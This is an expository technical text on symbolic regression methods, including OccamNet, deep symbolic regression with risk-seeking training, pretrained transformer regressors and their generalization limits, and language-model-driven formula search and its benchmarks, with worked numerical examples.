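Because OccamNet produces a formula in one pass, it is also easier to connect to other networks. In *OccamLLM*, Dugan et al. (2024) used the internal states of the language model Llama 3 to control an OccamNet that did the arithmetic. The combined system made no errors on single operations such as division and square roots.

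The layered design also makes it easy to reuse parts of a formula. On one real-world dataset, OccamNet returned

y = A²/(A + 2B), where B = x₁ + x₃ and A = sin(x₂) + B.

In the form the network found, this formula takes 15 operations as a tree but only seven as a graph that shares A and B. Dugan and colleagues consider this an example of too much reuse, which may keep the search away from better formulas. They suspect the cause is the high learning rate, which made each training step change the weights by a large amount. The approximate probability may also contribute, because it counts the edges behind a shared part more than once, so each training step strengthens those edges more.

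Because the network draws each input independently, it can't coordinate the inputs of an operation. Suppose that 2x and 2 both fit some data fairly well and x + 1 fits badly. The addition in the small network should then take x twice or 1 twice. But if each argument node takes x half the time, half of all the sums are x + 1. The network can avoid x + 1 altogether only by giving up either 2x or 2.

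The same problem arises in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which repeatedly draw candidates from a probability model and adjust the model towards the best ones. *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima* (2023) notes that on strings of zeros and ones, models that set each bit independently soon put almost all their probability on a single solution, so they are poorly suited to maintaining several good solutions.

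PIPE, an older method for sampling formulas, keeps a separate table of probabilities for each position in a tree. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* predicts that PIPE will do well when the parts of a program don't interact strongly, and worse when they do. *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) describes later methods that made the choice at each position depend on the operation above it.

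OccamNet is less restricted than this comparison suggests, because the draw at the output determines which other draws affect the formula. If the small network had a second addition, one addition could produce 2x and the other 2, and the output could switch between them without ever producing x + 1. Dugan and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the network explore very different kinds of formula at once. But this works only while the network has spare copies of the primitives, and each copy has the same input probabilities wherever the formula uses its result.

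Independence also limits which rules the network can enforce while drawing. A user could prevent log(exp(x)) by deleting the edges from exp to log. Banning any trigonometric function inside another is harder, because sin(x + cos(x)) uses one edge from the cosine to the addition and another from the addition to the sine. Deleting either edge would also exclude acceptable formulas. The program can instead check the complete formula and lower its fitness if it breaks the rule, as OccamNet's optional penalty for inconsistent units does.

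## Training the sampler and fitting constants

With equal starting weights, the network for the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), produces the correct formula about once in 500,000 draws. Training has to raise that probability using only the scores of the formulas that the network does draw. Dugan and colleagues train OccamNet by repeating four steps:

1. Draw R formulas.
2. Calculate the fitness K of each formula on a batch of data points.
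3. Keep the λ formulas with the highest fitness.
4. Change the weights so that the network becomes more likely to draw those λ formulas.

In the running example, the program draws 100 formulas per step, keeps 5 and uses batches of 1,000 points. Training stops when the λ best formulas all have the same fitness for 30 steps in a row, because they are then almost certainly versions of one formula. If the network has several outputs, the program ranks the formulas separately for each output.

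The fitness of a formula f is a sum over the data points (x, y) in the batch:

K = Σ (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(f(x) − y)²/(2σ²)).

Each term is the height of a bell curve of width σ centred on the true value, so it is largest when the formula's prediction is exact and almost zero when the prediction is off by several σ.

For each formula it keeps, the program then reduces the loss −K·log q, where q is the probability of drawing that formula. This raises q, with a stronger effect when K is larger. Learning only from the best samples comes from the risk-seeking training of Petersen and colleagues.

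### One training step by hand

The small network from the previous section has inputs x and 1, one addition, one multiplication and equal starting weights. Suppose that the target is x², the data are the points (2, 4) and (3, 9), and σ, the temperature and the step size are all 1. If the two samples kept are x² and 2x, one step changes the probabilities as follows:

| Function | Values at x = 2 and 3 | Fitness K | Probability before | Probability after |
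|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 4, 9 | 0.798 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| 2x | 4, 6 | 0.403 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| x + 1 | 3, 4 | 0.242 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| x | 2, 3 | 0.054 | 0.375 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.004 | 0.313 | 0.212 |

The fitness of 2x is half the maximum because it fits the first point exactly, even though it misses the second by 3. A formula that missed both points by 2 would have a lower mean squared error than 2x (4 against 4.5) but only about a quarter of its fitness.

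The last column follows from the softmax function. When a kept formula uses source i at some node, the step adds K·(1 − pᵢ) to the weight of that source and subtracts K·pⱼ from the weight of every other source j. At the output, all four sources start with a probability of 0.25 and a weight that can be set to 0. Their new weights are

- multiplication: 0.798 × 0.75 − 0.403 × 0.25 = 0.498
- addition: 0.403 × 0.75 − 0.798 × 0.25 = 0.103
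- x and 1: −(0.798 + 0.403) × 0.25 = −0.300 each.

The output now takes the multiplication with probability e^0.498/(e^0.498 + e^0.103 + 2e^−0.300) = 0.388.

The multiplication has two argument nodes, and x² uses x at both. At each node the weight of x rises by 0.798 × 0.5 = 0.399 and the weight of 1 falls by the same amount, so the probability of x becomes 0.690. The new probability of x² is therefore 0.388 × 0.690 × 0.690 = 0.185, almost three times the old one.

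Dugan and colleagues change this plain step in two ways. They divide the fitness of the second-best formula by 2, that of the third-best by 3, and so on, which speeds up training. In this example, the division would leave 2x at 0.068 and bring x² to 0.194. They also use Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Without such scaling, the step size would depend heavily on σ, because the largest possible K is proportional to 1/σ.

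### Operations without derivatives

The program treats K as a constant in the loss −K·log q and differentiates only log q, which depends on the edge weights and not on what the operations do. Training a formula network, however, requires the derivative of every unit. This rules out units such as step functions, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't adjust the weights that feed into them.

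OccamNet can therefore use MIN, MAX and bitwise operations such as XOR. It can also use a conditional with four inputs: two numbers to compare and a result for each outcome. With MIN and MAX among its primitives, it learned to sort three numbers in most runs. The failed runs got only the second number wrong, and its formula is the hardest to write. The middle value of a, b and c is MAX(MIN(a, b), MIN(MAX(a, b), c)), while the smallest is MIN(MIN(a, b), c).

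The fitness doesn't need to be differentiable, so users can subtract penalties for things they can only count or check, such as the number of operations or a mismatch of units. The drawback is that the score shows how well a formula such as x + 1 fits but provides no information about how to change it.

### What the settings trade off

The width σ determines how much fitness a nearly correct formula gets. In the running example, the tempting but wrong line x − 1 would get about 64% of the maximum fitness at σ = 1 if the data were spread evenly between −6 and 6. It would get almost none at σ = 0.0001, the value Dugan and colleagues list for this problem. But a small σ also gives almost every other formula a fitness near zero, which leaves little information for improving the sampler. In their tests on two easier functions, the choice of σ mattered little. All runs succeeded when they made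 σ ten or a hundred times larger or smaller, and training took at most 80 steps longer.

A small λ limits training to the best samples. In an earlier version of the method, Costa and colleagues found that updating on every sampled formula easily led to poor solutions. One reason is that common formulas get more updates than rare ones. In the small network, x + 1 comes up twice as often as 2x, so it would have a larger total effect on training (0.125 × 0.242 = 0.030 against 0.063 × 0.403 = 0.025) even though it fits worse. But if λ is too small, training ignores useful parts of the formulas ranked just below the best.

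Drawing more formulas per step reduces the number of steps but not necessarily the total work. On sin(3x + 2), training took 680 steps with 50 formulas per step, 390 with 100, and 200 with 250. That is 34,000, 39,000 and 50,000 formulas in total.

A higher temperature keeps the network exploring for longer. It reduces both the gradient and the effect of each change in weight, so doubling the temperature cuts the effect of a plain gradient step to about a quarter. At a temperature of 2, the step above would have raised x² only to 0.085. Dugan and colleagues also tried raising, lowering and oscillating the temperature and σ during training, but found no benefit.

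### Fitting free constants

To search for formulas with unknown constants, the user supplies primitives such as x + c, c·x and x^c. The program draws a batch of formulas, fits the constants in each one by gradient descent, then calculates the fitness and updates the network. It stores the fitted values to reuse when the same formula comes up again.

The order matters because a good structure can score badly with the wrong constant. On the two data points above, c·x has a fitness of 0.05 at c = 1 and 0.41 at c = 2.69, the value that minimizes the squared error.

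This inner step uses gradient descent, which needs derivatives with respect to the constants, so it can't adjust the threshold in a conditional, for example. Dugan and colleagues note that any other method of fitting constants would work instead.

On data from 10.5x^3.1, OccamNet found the form and both constants in all ten runs, but it took an average of 553 seconds. It needed 5 seconds for 2x² + 3x, which it built without free constants. According to *OccamNet_Versions*, druidowm's guide to the project's code, all the versions in the PyTorch library that fit constants are slow, and the fast one for graphics processors can't fit them.

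Dugan and colleagues ran their tests on 15 real-world datasets without free constants. Since OccamNet still did better than a rival program that used them, they suggest that constants may not be essential for such data. Some of the formulas point the other way. For one dataset, OccamNet and a genetic programming method both arrived at

y = cos(sin(x₁ − x₂)) · (sin(x₂) + x₀ + x₁) · cos(x₂/x₂).

The last factor is cos(1), or about 0.54. Both searches seem to have built it from the available operations because the formula needed a constant there.

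Balla and colleagues expect the constants learned in training to fit slightly worse than constants from ordinary least squares. They suggest keeping the form of the formula that OccamNet finds and refitting its constants.

OccamNet can also be fitted to several datasets that should follow the same law with different constants. It draws one formula, fits the constants separately to each dataset, and scores the formula on the combined error. It was tested this way on five two-year cycles of measles in the UK. In the standard model of an epidemic, the infected share i of the population changes at the rate βis − γi, where s is the share still susceptible, β measures how easily the disease spreads, and γ is the recovery rate. When fitted to each cycle alone, OccamNet found the term βis in only one of the five and never found the full expression. When fitted to all five together, it found βis −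 γi along with some much smaller extra terms.

### Applying a formula repeatedly

Some programs apply the same rule several times, as a loop does. To search for these, the user sets a maximum depth D. For each sampled formula f, the method also tests f(f(x)), f(f(f(x))) and so on, up to D applications of f. It then ranks all R × D candidates together and updates the edges of f as usual. The network's architecture doesn't change. With D = 2, the small network could produce x⁴ by applying x² twice, although its single layer can't build x⁴ directly.

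One test function squares x if x < 2 and halves it otherwise, and applies this rule four times. Starting from 3, the values are 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and about 1.27. The final curve is very irregular, but the rule is short, and OccamNet found both the rule and the number of repetitions in every run.

The rule is repeated the same number of times for every input. A loop can stop at different times for different inputs only if the rule contains a conditional that leaves finished values unchanged and D is large enough for the slowest input.

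### Equations with no output variable

Sometimes the data have no output column, only variables that satisfy some equation, such as x₀x₁ = 1. OccamNet can search for such an implicit equation by looking for a function of x₀ and x₁ that equals 1 at every data point. The points can be in any order, whereas Eureqa sometimes needs them ordered because it estimates derivatives from neighbouring points.

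The difficulty is that x₀/x₀ also equals 1 at every point, whatever the data. Dugan and colleagues therefore subtract penalties from the fitness, measured as shares of the largest possible K:

- about 0.7 if the formula contains an operation that simplifies away, as in x₀/x₀ or 1·x₀
- about 0.7 for each fitted constant that makes an operation nearly pointless, as in x₀^0.0001
- about 0.1 for each operation and 0.15 for each constant.

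With these penalties, x₀·x₁ keeps 90% of the maximum fitness and x₀/x₀ keeps 20%. If the penalties bring a formula's fitness below zero and the formula is still among the λ best, the training step makes it less probable.

The penalty on operations suits only short formulas. At 0.1 per operation, it would reduce the fitness of a formula with ten operations to zero, even if the formula fitted the data perfectly. Dugan and colleagues used the penalty mainly on equations that need two layers, and left it out for the running example.

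After a penalty was added for expressions that simplify to 1, the network produced others that only stay close to 1. For instance, cos(x/2) stays above 0.87 between x = −1 and x = 1. No algebra program would simplify it to 1, so the penalty for such expressions is based on their outputs. If the average output of a cosine is within 0.25 of 1 or −1, the formula gets a penalty that grows as the average gets closer. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, cos(x/2) averages 0.96, so its penalty is about 73% of the maximum fitness. Similar penalties apply to squares and cubes that stay near 0, and to sines of small numbers, where sin(x) is almost the same as x.

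Dugan and colleagues argue that these checks should rarely penalize a legitimate formula, but one of their test equations, x₀/cos(x₁) = 1, may be an exception. The cosine averages 0.84 if x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct answer then loses about 19% of the maximum fitness on a typical batch. OccamNet still found the correct answer in all ten runs.

Costa and colleagues give a further reason for training on several good samples at once. The constant 1 always fits x₀x₁ = 1 perfectly, but a partly right formula containing x₀ should also become more probable, and it can if λ is greater than 1. However, they list λ = 1 for this equation, so the penalties probably mattered most in that test.

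### Building on partly right formulas

In the run mentioned earlier, the correct formula became more than 100 times as probable before the network first drew it. Such a large gain is possible because the formula shares edges with other formulas, and moderate increases in the probabilities of those edges multiply together.

The running example shows how this could happen. The formula x²/(x + 1) fits the data fairly well. At x = 6 it is off by 0.11, while the line x − 1 is off by 0.25. Five of the seven edges in the formula's graph also appear in the graph of the correct formula, x·s/(s + 1) with s = x + 1. The two graphs differ in the second input of the multiplication and in the denominator.

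Suppose the weights start equal and training on x²/(x + 1) raises the probability of each of its seven edges to 60%. The correct formula shares five of those edges, which makes it about 700 times as probable. At the two nodes where the graphs differ, the correct formula's edges each lose a little over half their probability. Overall, the correct formula becomes about 137 times as probable as at the start, even though the network may never have drawn it.

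If training continues on the wrong formula, the correct one loses the probability it gained. When the wrong formula's edges reach 95% probability, the correct formula is only 21 times as probable as at the start, and at 99% the gain is gone. The network therefore has to sample the correct formula while the wrong one is still only moderately likely. In the run Dugan and colleagues report, a wrong formula had a high probability early in training before the correct one overtook it.

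If the sampler doesn't draw the better formula in time, training converges too early. The best samples agree with each other step after step, which satisfies the stopping rule, but the fit is still poor. A new run with different random draws may settle on another formula. Another sign of early convergence is a block that repeats within a formula for no clear reason, as in the real-world formula A²/(A + 2B) from the previous section. For the real-world datasets, Dugan and colleagues used a learning rate of 1, two hundred times the rate in the running example, so that training would settle at all among more than 10³⁰ possible formulas. The version on a graphics processor, which drew many more formulas before each step, repeated blocks less often. A lower learning rate and more samples can help, as can a higher output temperature or a smaller σ, especially in deep networks.

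### Other failures and their signs

Training can also settle on a formula that is nearly equivalent to the right one. On x₀²(x₀ + 1)/x₁⁵, OccamNet often replaced x₀²(x₀ + 1) with x₀³. The two are close in relative terms when x₀ is large. When x₀ is small and x₁ is large, both formulas are close to zero (0.008 and 0.004 at x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 3). This failure shows up as a good overall fit whose remaining errors follow a pattern. Here the error is exactly x₀²/x₁⁵, which grows with x₀ and shrinks as x₁ increases. Similarly, on data from eˣ between 0 and 1, OccamNet found 1 + x + x²/2 but never the next term of the series, x³/6, which is at most 0.17 in that range.

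An unexpected formula can still be correct. Given sines, addition, division, 2 and π, OccamNet was expected to find cos(x) = sin(x + π/2). Whenever it succeeded, it instead returned sin(2x)/(2·sin(x)), which equals cos(x) except where sin(x) = 0 and the formula is undefined.

Some formulas, such as c/(x − x), are undefined for every c, while others, such as x^c with negative x, are defined only for certain values of c. The program can't easily determine which kind it has, so when a formula's output is undefined, it tries up to 100 other random sets of constants before giving up. At first, Dugan and colleagues ignored formulas that stayed undefined, but these became more common during training. Penalties lowered the probabilities of many other formulas, and because probabilities must add up to one, those of the ignored formulas rose. They now give undefined formulas a negative fitness, but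 if it is too negative, valid formulas that share edges with them also become less likely.

Overfitting gets worse as the search grows, because a program that tries more formulas is more likely to find one that matches the noise. On all 15 real-world datasets, training error was lower with 64,000 formulas per step than with 250. But as the number of formulas increased, validation error first fell and then rose on six of the datasets, and it did not fall at all on two more. Most of these datasets had about 200 rows or fewer.

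Validation error can also be unreliable when there are few validation data and the user chooses among many runs. On a dataset with 48 rows, the formula with the lowest validation error, 0.17, had a test error of 1.66.

Small constants with no obvious role can be another sign of overfitting. Balla and colleagues used OccamNet to fit predator-prey equations to 21 yearly counts of lynx and hares in Canada. It found the terms of the standard model but also added the constants −0.449 and 0.188, which were tiny compared with the other terms. Balla and colleagues suggest either ignoring such constants or raising the penalty on constants and training again, which would give a slightly worse fit that may hold up better on new data.

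## Generating formulas one symbol at a time

OccamNet draws all the connections of a formula at once, so no draw can depend on another. A sampler that generates a formula one symbol at a time can base each choice on all the symbols before it. Deep symbolic regression trains a new sampler of this kind for each dataset. Later systems either use a network trained once on millions of synthetic datasets or use a general-purpose language model to generate candidate formulas.

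### Sampling in prefix order

Deep symbolic regression writes formulas in prefix order, which puts each operator before its inputs. The numerator of the running example, x² + x, becomes + × x x x. Prefix order needs no brackets because every operator takes a fixed number of inputs.

The program counts the places in the expression tree that still need a symbol. The count starts at one. An operator with two inputs fills one place and opens two, so it raises the count by one, while a variable or constant lowers it by one. The formula is complete when the count reaches zero.

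A recurrent network supplies the probabilities for each symbol. Its internal state depends on all the earlier symbols, and Petersen and colleagues also give it the parent and sibling of the next symbol. The parent is the operator that takes the symbol as an input, and the sibling is that operator's other input, if the network has already generated it. This helps because neighbours in the sequence can be far apart in the tree. In + × x x x, the last x follows an input of the multiplication but is an input of the addition.

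With some invented probabilities, the network could write x² + x like this:

| Parent | Sibling | Symbol drawn | Probability | Places left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | + | 0.30 | 2 |
| + | none | × | 0.25 | 3 |
| × | none | x | 0.50 | 2 |
| × | x | x | 0.60 | 1 |
| + | × | x | 0.40 | 0 |

The probability of the whole formula is the product, 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.009. This value is exact, whereas OccamNet's is an approximation. The sequence + x × x x also means x² + x, but it has its own probability.

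Because each symbol depends on the earlier ones, the network can choose each input of an operation based on the inputs before it. Suppose again that 2x and 2 fit some data well and x + 1 fits badly. The network writes 2x as + x x and 2 as + 1 1, with the operator first. It can always write x after + x and 1 after + 1, so that it samples both good formulas and never x + 1. A single addition in OccamNet can't do this.

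The drawback is that a prefix sequence describes a tree, so a repeated subexpression has to be written out each time. In the running example, with 1 as the only constant, the network has to write x + 1 correctly twice: ÷ × x + x 1 + + x 1 1.

### Training for the best sample

Petersen and colleagues give each formula a reward R = 1/(1 + E), where E is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true outputs. A formula with no error gets 1, and one that always predicts the average output gets 0.5.

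The ordinary way to train a sampler on rewards is the policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. It maximizes the average reward,

J = Σ p(f)·R(f),

where p(f) is the probability of drawing f. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(f)·∇p(f). Since ∇p = p·∇log p, this equals

∇J = Σ p(f)·R(f)·∇log p(f),

which is the average of R·∇log p over formulas drawn from the network. The program can therefore estimate it from a batch of samples. In practice it subtracts a baseline from R, such as a running average of past rewards, so that formulas better than the baseline become more probable and the rest less so.

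The user needs one good formula, not a high average reward. Suppose one sampler always draws formulas with a reward of 0.8, while another draws a perfect formula (reward 1) 5% of the time and formulas with a reward of 0.5 otherwise. The averages are 0.8 and 0.525, so the ordinary gradient favours the first sampler, even though only the second ever finds a perfect formula.

Risk-seeking training instead maximizes the average reward of the best fraction ε of the samples. Let t be the threshold that a fraction ε of draws reach or exceed. The new objective is

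J_ε = (1/ε)·Σ p(f)·R(f), summed over formulas with R(f) ≥ t.

Its gradient is harder to find because a change in the weights also moves t. Petersen and colleagues adapt a proof from work on avoiding bad outcomes, which goes as follows if rewards vary continuously:

1. A small change in the weights alters the sum in two ways. The probabilities of formulas above the threshold change, which contributes Σ R·∇p. The threshold also moves, and some formulas drop out of the top group. If they carry probability m, the sum loses t·m, since each of them has a reward of t.
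2. The top group always has a total probability of ε. Whatever the formulas above the threshold gain must therefore equal what drops out, so m = Σ ∇p.
3. Substituting for m gives ∇J_ε = (1/ε)·Σ (R − t)·∇p, which is the average of (R − t)·∇log p over the top group.

The program estimates this by drawing 1,000 formulas, keeping the best 50 and weighting each by how far its reward exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a formula with a reward of 0.90 gets a weight of 0.10, and one exactly at the threshold gets a weight of zero. OccamNet subtracts no threshold, so it normally raises the probability of even the worst formula it keeps. Petersen and colleagues add a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out.

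By the end of training the network to find √x, the ordinary gradient had the higher average reward, but risk-seeking training had better formulas at the top of each batch and a better best formula overall.

### The Nguyen test

Between 2019 and 2021, Petersen and colleagues tested the method on the Nguyen problems, a common benchmark of 12 short formulas. Each problem had 20 noise-free data points. They made 100 runs per problem and allowed two million formula evaluations per run, except for the commercial program Eureqa, which ran in its longest mode. A run counted as a recovery only if it produced a formula exactly equivalent to the original.

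| Formula | Risk-seeking | Ordinary gradient | Genetic programming | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 1% | 100% | 70% |
| sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1 | 72% | 5% | 45% | 73% |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35% | 3% | 0% | 85% |
| √x | 96% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| x^y | 100% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 46.7% | 60.1% | 73.9% |

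The comparison with the ordinary gradient is the most informative because both versions used the same network, rules and number of evaluations. A third version, which repeatedly raised the probability of the ten best formulas found so far, averaged 75.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from concentrating on the best samples, however they are weighted.

The comparison with the other programs is less controlled. Petersen and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method and of genetic programming on two of the 12 test problems, while Eureqa had no settings to tune. The average also does not show the large differences between formulas, such as Eureqa's clear lead on the sum of logarithms.

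No method recovered the last formula, Nguyen-12, although it was in the search space. It takes 21 symbols if one writes ½y² as y·y·y/(y + y), and the limit was 30. One likely reason is the range of the data. With x and y between 0 and 1, the sum of the terms in x never exceeds 0.11 in size, while the sum of the terms in y reaches 0.5. A formula that has the y terms right and replaces the x terms with their average gets a reward of about 0.8, so a sampler can get stuck on such formulas.

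### Learning from synthetic formulas

Deep symbolic regression starts training from scratch on each new dataset. Its network also never receives the data as input, so the data affect it only through the rewards. OccamNet has both limitations too. *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeSymReS, a method that removes them. It uses a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, trained to take a dataset as input and output a formula for it.

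The training data are easy to produce, because a computer can generate formulas and calculate their values. Biggio and colleagues generated 10 million skeletons, which are formulas with placeholders for constants. To make a training example, the program picks a skeleton, fills in random constants, picks random inputs and calculates the outputs. The transformer takes these points as input and learns to predict the skeleton symbol by symbol. The loss for each symbol is −log of the probability the transformer gives to the correct one. The correct formula is known, so this stage needs no rewards. Training a network of 26 million weights took three days on one graphics processor.

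For new data, the program reads the points, lists the 32 skeletons it rates most probable, fits their constants and keeps the formula with the smallest error. On 52 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, it matched the best accuracy of genetic programming more than a thousand times faster. However, the skeletons of all 52 equations were among the 10 million used in training, with different constants and inputs. Biggio and colleagues also tested 200 formulas outside the training set, and NeSymReS still beat the other programs under most time limits.

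A skeleton leaves a lot undetermined, since sin(cx) can be nearly a straight line or a rapid oscillation depending on c. In 2022, Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, in *End-to-end Symbolic Regression with Transformers*, therefore trained a transformer called E2E to write the constants too. One of their examples is sin(10x)·exp(0.1y):

- A transformer that predicted only skeletons chose the wrong form, and fitting its constants gave −sin(1.7x)·(0.059y + 0.19).
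- E2E wrote sin(9.9x)·exp(0.1y), and fitting from those values gave the exact formula.
- When the fitting started from random constants instead, the same correct form ended up as −sin(0.095x)·exp(0.27y).

E2E's predictions stayed within 0.1% of the true values for 29% of the 10,000 test formulas, compared with 17% for the skeleton version. E2E also accepts up to ten input variables, while NeSymReS accepts three.

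### Copying and generalization

What a pre-trained model learned from its synthetic formulas limits how well it can generalize. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested this on 144 known formulas in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*. For each model, they generated data inside the range of inputs used in its training, in a smaller part of that range, and entirely outside it.

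NeSymReS recovered 31% of the formulas when the inputs covered its training range. It recovered markedly fewer when the inputs covered a smaller part of that range or went outside it. PySR, a genetic programming system, recovered about 45% in all three cases. Part of the gap comes from formulas with more than three variables, which NeSymReS can't handle, but this limit doesn't explain why its recovery depends on the input range.

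E2E recovered almost none of the true formulas in any of the three cases, even though it fitted the data well. For the force on a charge q in an electric field E, the true formula is F = q·E. On data from outside its training range, E2E returned 1.02q·E + 0.014q − 0.039E. The values are close, but the 0.014q term would suggest to a physicist that a force remains when the field is zero.

Slightly shifting or stretching the range of x stopped most of the pre-trained models from recovering even y = x², and adding a little noise to y stopped nearly all of them.

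E2E rescales all inputs to a standard range, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because rescaling also changes the formula. If x lies between 9 and 11 and the network works with u = x − 10, then x² becomes u² + 20u + 100. The network has to get both constants right for the result to simplify back to x².

In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Sato and Sato (2025) found a more basic limitation, which appears even inside the training range. They trained NeSymReS on 100,000 formulas with a reduced set of operators, then gave it data from 150 formulas whose structures were not in the training set. More than 97% of the expression trees it generated were copies from the training set. In a more realistic test with a similar model and 1.5 million training formulas, fewer than 12% of the generated formulas were new. Adding training formulas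 helped at first, but the benefit levelled off.

Kamienny and colleagues argued that E2E can't simply memorize, because its training functions have random constants and so almost never repeat. Sato and Sato didn't test E2E, but their results show that this argument is weak, because a model can be trained on new constants every time and still reuse only the structures in its training data.

They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a transformer has written "x₁² + sin(x₂) +" and needs one more variable. To choose the right one, it would have to work out how well each option fits the data. Sato and Sato prove that a transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can't always do this in a single pass once formulas are long enough, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. The theorem does not apply to any particular short formula, and a program can avoid the difficulty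 by trying each variable and comparing the errors. Deep symbolic regression and OccamNet learn from such trials, while NeSymReS can only sample again if its first candidates are poor.

Sato and Sato then tried three ways of using more computation on each new dataset:

- Considering 150 candidates instead of 5 improved the fit, although most formulas were still copies.
- A tree search that scored partly written formulas produced many new structures but a worse fit.
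- Extracting pieces from the best formulas so far and giving them to the model as hints improved both.

New structures are therefore useful only if the model can tell which of them suit the data.

*GenSR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to searching after pre-training. A small edit to a formula can change its values completely, while cos²(x) and 1 − sin²(x) look different but have the same values. The network therefore learns to represent formulas as points in a continuous space, where nearby points tend to have similar structures and values. For a new dataset, the network picks out a promising region. The program then draws points from that region, converts them to formulas, fits the constants and moves the region towards the best results.

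### Rewarding fit after pre-training

Voigt and colleagues doubt that larger training sets will fix the generalization problem and call for new kinds of model. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) argue that the problem comes from how researchers have trained existing models. Their system, RASR, appeared in October 2026 and changes the training in two ways.

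RASR's synthetic data look more like real tables than those of earlier generators, which usually drew the inputs from simple distributions and added no noise. RASR's generator takes its inputs from random networks of cause and effect, so columns can be correlated or redundant, and some have no role in the formula. It adds noise to 60% of the datasets. It also chooses constants to suit the inputs, so that exponentials don't overflow and one term of a sum doesn't make the others negligible. The main model has 94 million weights and was trained on about 62 million of these datasets.

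In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes 128 formulas for each synthetic dataset. The program fits each formula's constants on one part of the data and scores the fit on another, using the same reward as deep symbolic regression, 1/(1 + E), minus a penalty for the formula's size. This stage doesn't use the correct formula, so half the datasets can come from functions that may be impossible to express with the available operators.

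The update favours the best formulas in each group. If r is a formula's score after the size penalty, its weight in the update is

(1/β)·(e^(βr)/mean(e^(βr)) − 1), with β = 4.

For three formulas with scores of −1, 0 and 1, the weights are −0.25, −0.24 and 0.49. Training therefore lowers the probability of the middle formula almost as strongly as that of the worst one. An ordinary update that compares each score with the group's average would give the middle formula a weight of zero. RASR has the same aim as risk-seeking training, but it trains once across many datasets instead of starting again for each.

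Reinforcement learning shortened the formulas that RASR returns from 37.4 to 27.5 symbols on average, cut the time per dataset from 762 to 133 seconds, and improved the fit. The new training data also helped. Otte and colleagues trained two smaller models, one on the new data and one on data in the earlier style. To match the best method on each real-world dataset, the error of the model trained on the new data would have had to fall by 9.5% on average, compared with 18.3% for the other model.

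These results, along with RASR's top average rank for fit on a recent benchmark, support the view that training was limiting such models. They don't settle the question Voigt and colleagues raised, because they measure fit rather than recovery, and E2E also fitted well but recovered almost no formulas.

### Language models as proposers

A language model has read physics and biology textbooks, so it can suggest formulas that suit the subject. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, use this knowledge in a loop:

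1. The prompt describes the problem and the variables in words and includes a few earlier formulas.
2. The language model writes several new candidates as short Python programs, with placeholders for the constants.
3. An ordinary optimizer fits the constants and calculates the error, and the system discards programs that fail to run or take too long.
4. Candidates that improve on the best so far join a store of good programs. The next prompt draws its examples from this store, with a preference for accurate and short ones.

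The loop resembles genetic programming, with the language model in place of random mutation and recombination. The language model's weights don't change, so the distribution over formulas shifts only because the examples in the prompt get better. The system runs several separate stores in parallel to keep the search varied.

In tests with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, LLM-SR found more accurate equations than the other symbolic regression programs, especially outside the range of the data, and needed fewer attempts. Later systems, such as DrSR, use the same general approach. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-SR and DrSR on 50 problems with known formulas. On a 100-point scale for closeness to the true formula, LLM-SR scored 36, DrSR scored 40, and DSO, the successor to deep symbolic regression, scored 43. Prior knowledge did not give the language models a general advantage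 on these problems.

### Discovery or recall

If the prompt mentions two charges, a distance and a force, a language model can write Coulomb's law without looking at the data. LLM-SR reached a low error on the Feynman equations in fewer than 20 rounds, which Shojaee and colleagues interpret as recitation. They therefore wrote test problems of their own, such as an oscillator whose acceleration is

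F·sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x·cos(x),

where x is the position and v the velocity. The separate terms are familiar, but no textbook combines them like this.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, expanded this idea into a benchmark of 239 problems. For 111 of them, they took a Feynman equation and swapped the output with one of the inputs. For example, Coulomb's law could become the task of using the force and the charges to find the distance, r = √(kq₁q₂/F). They kept the new formulas about as long as the originals and removed any that a language model solved without data.

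The other 128 problems combine known terms with an invented one. For a chemical reaction, the equation might combine the usual rate −kA², where A is a concentration, with the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o generated the terms and checked that they were new in that setting, a numerical solver confirmed that the equations had solutions, and two experts judged whether the equations were plausible.

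As a further control, Shojaee and colleagues asked language models for the formulas without showing them any data. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.2% of the rearranged problems. Of the problems with invented terms, it solved 4.5% of those from physics and none from chemistry, biology or materials science. Inventing terms therefore controls for recall better than rearranging formulas does. A model that has memorized Coulomb's law can rearrange it by algebra, which takes some reasoning but no discovery from data.

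Given data and 1,000 calls to a language model per problem, the best system solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems, and the best result on the problems with invented terms was 28.1%. GPT-4o decided whether each answer had the correct form, ignoring the constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130.

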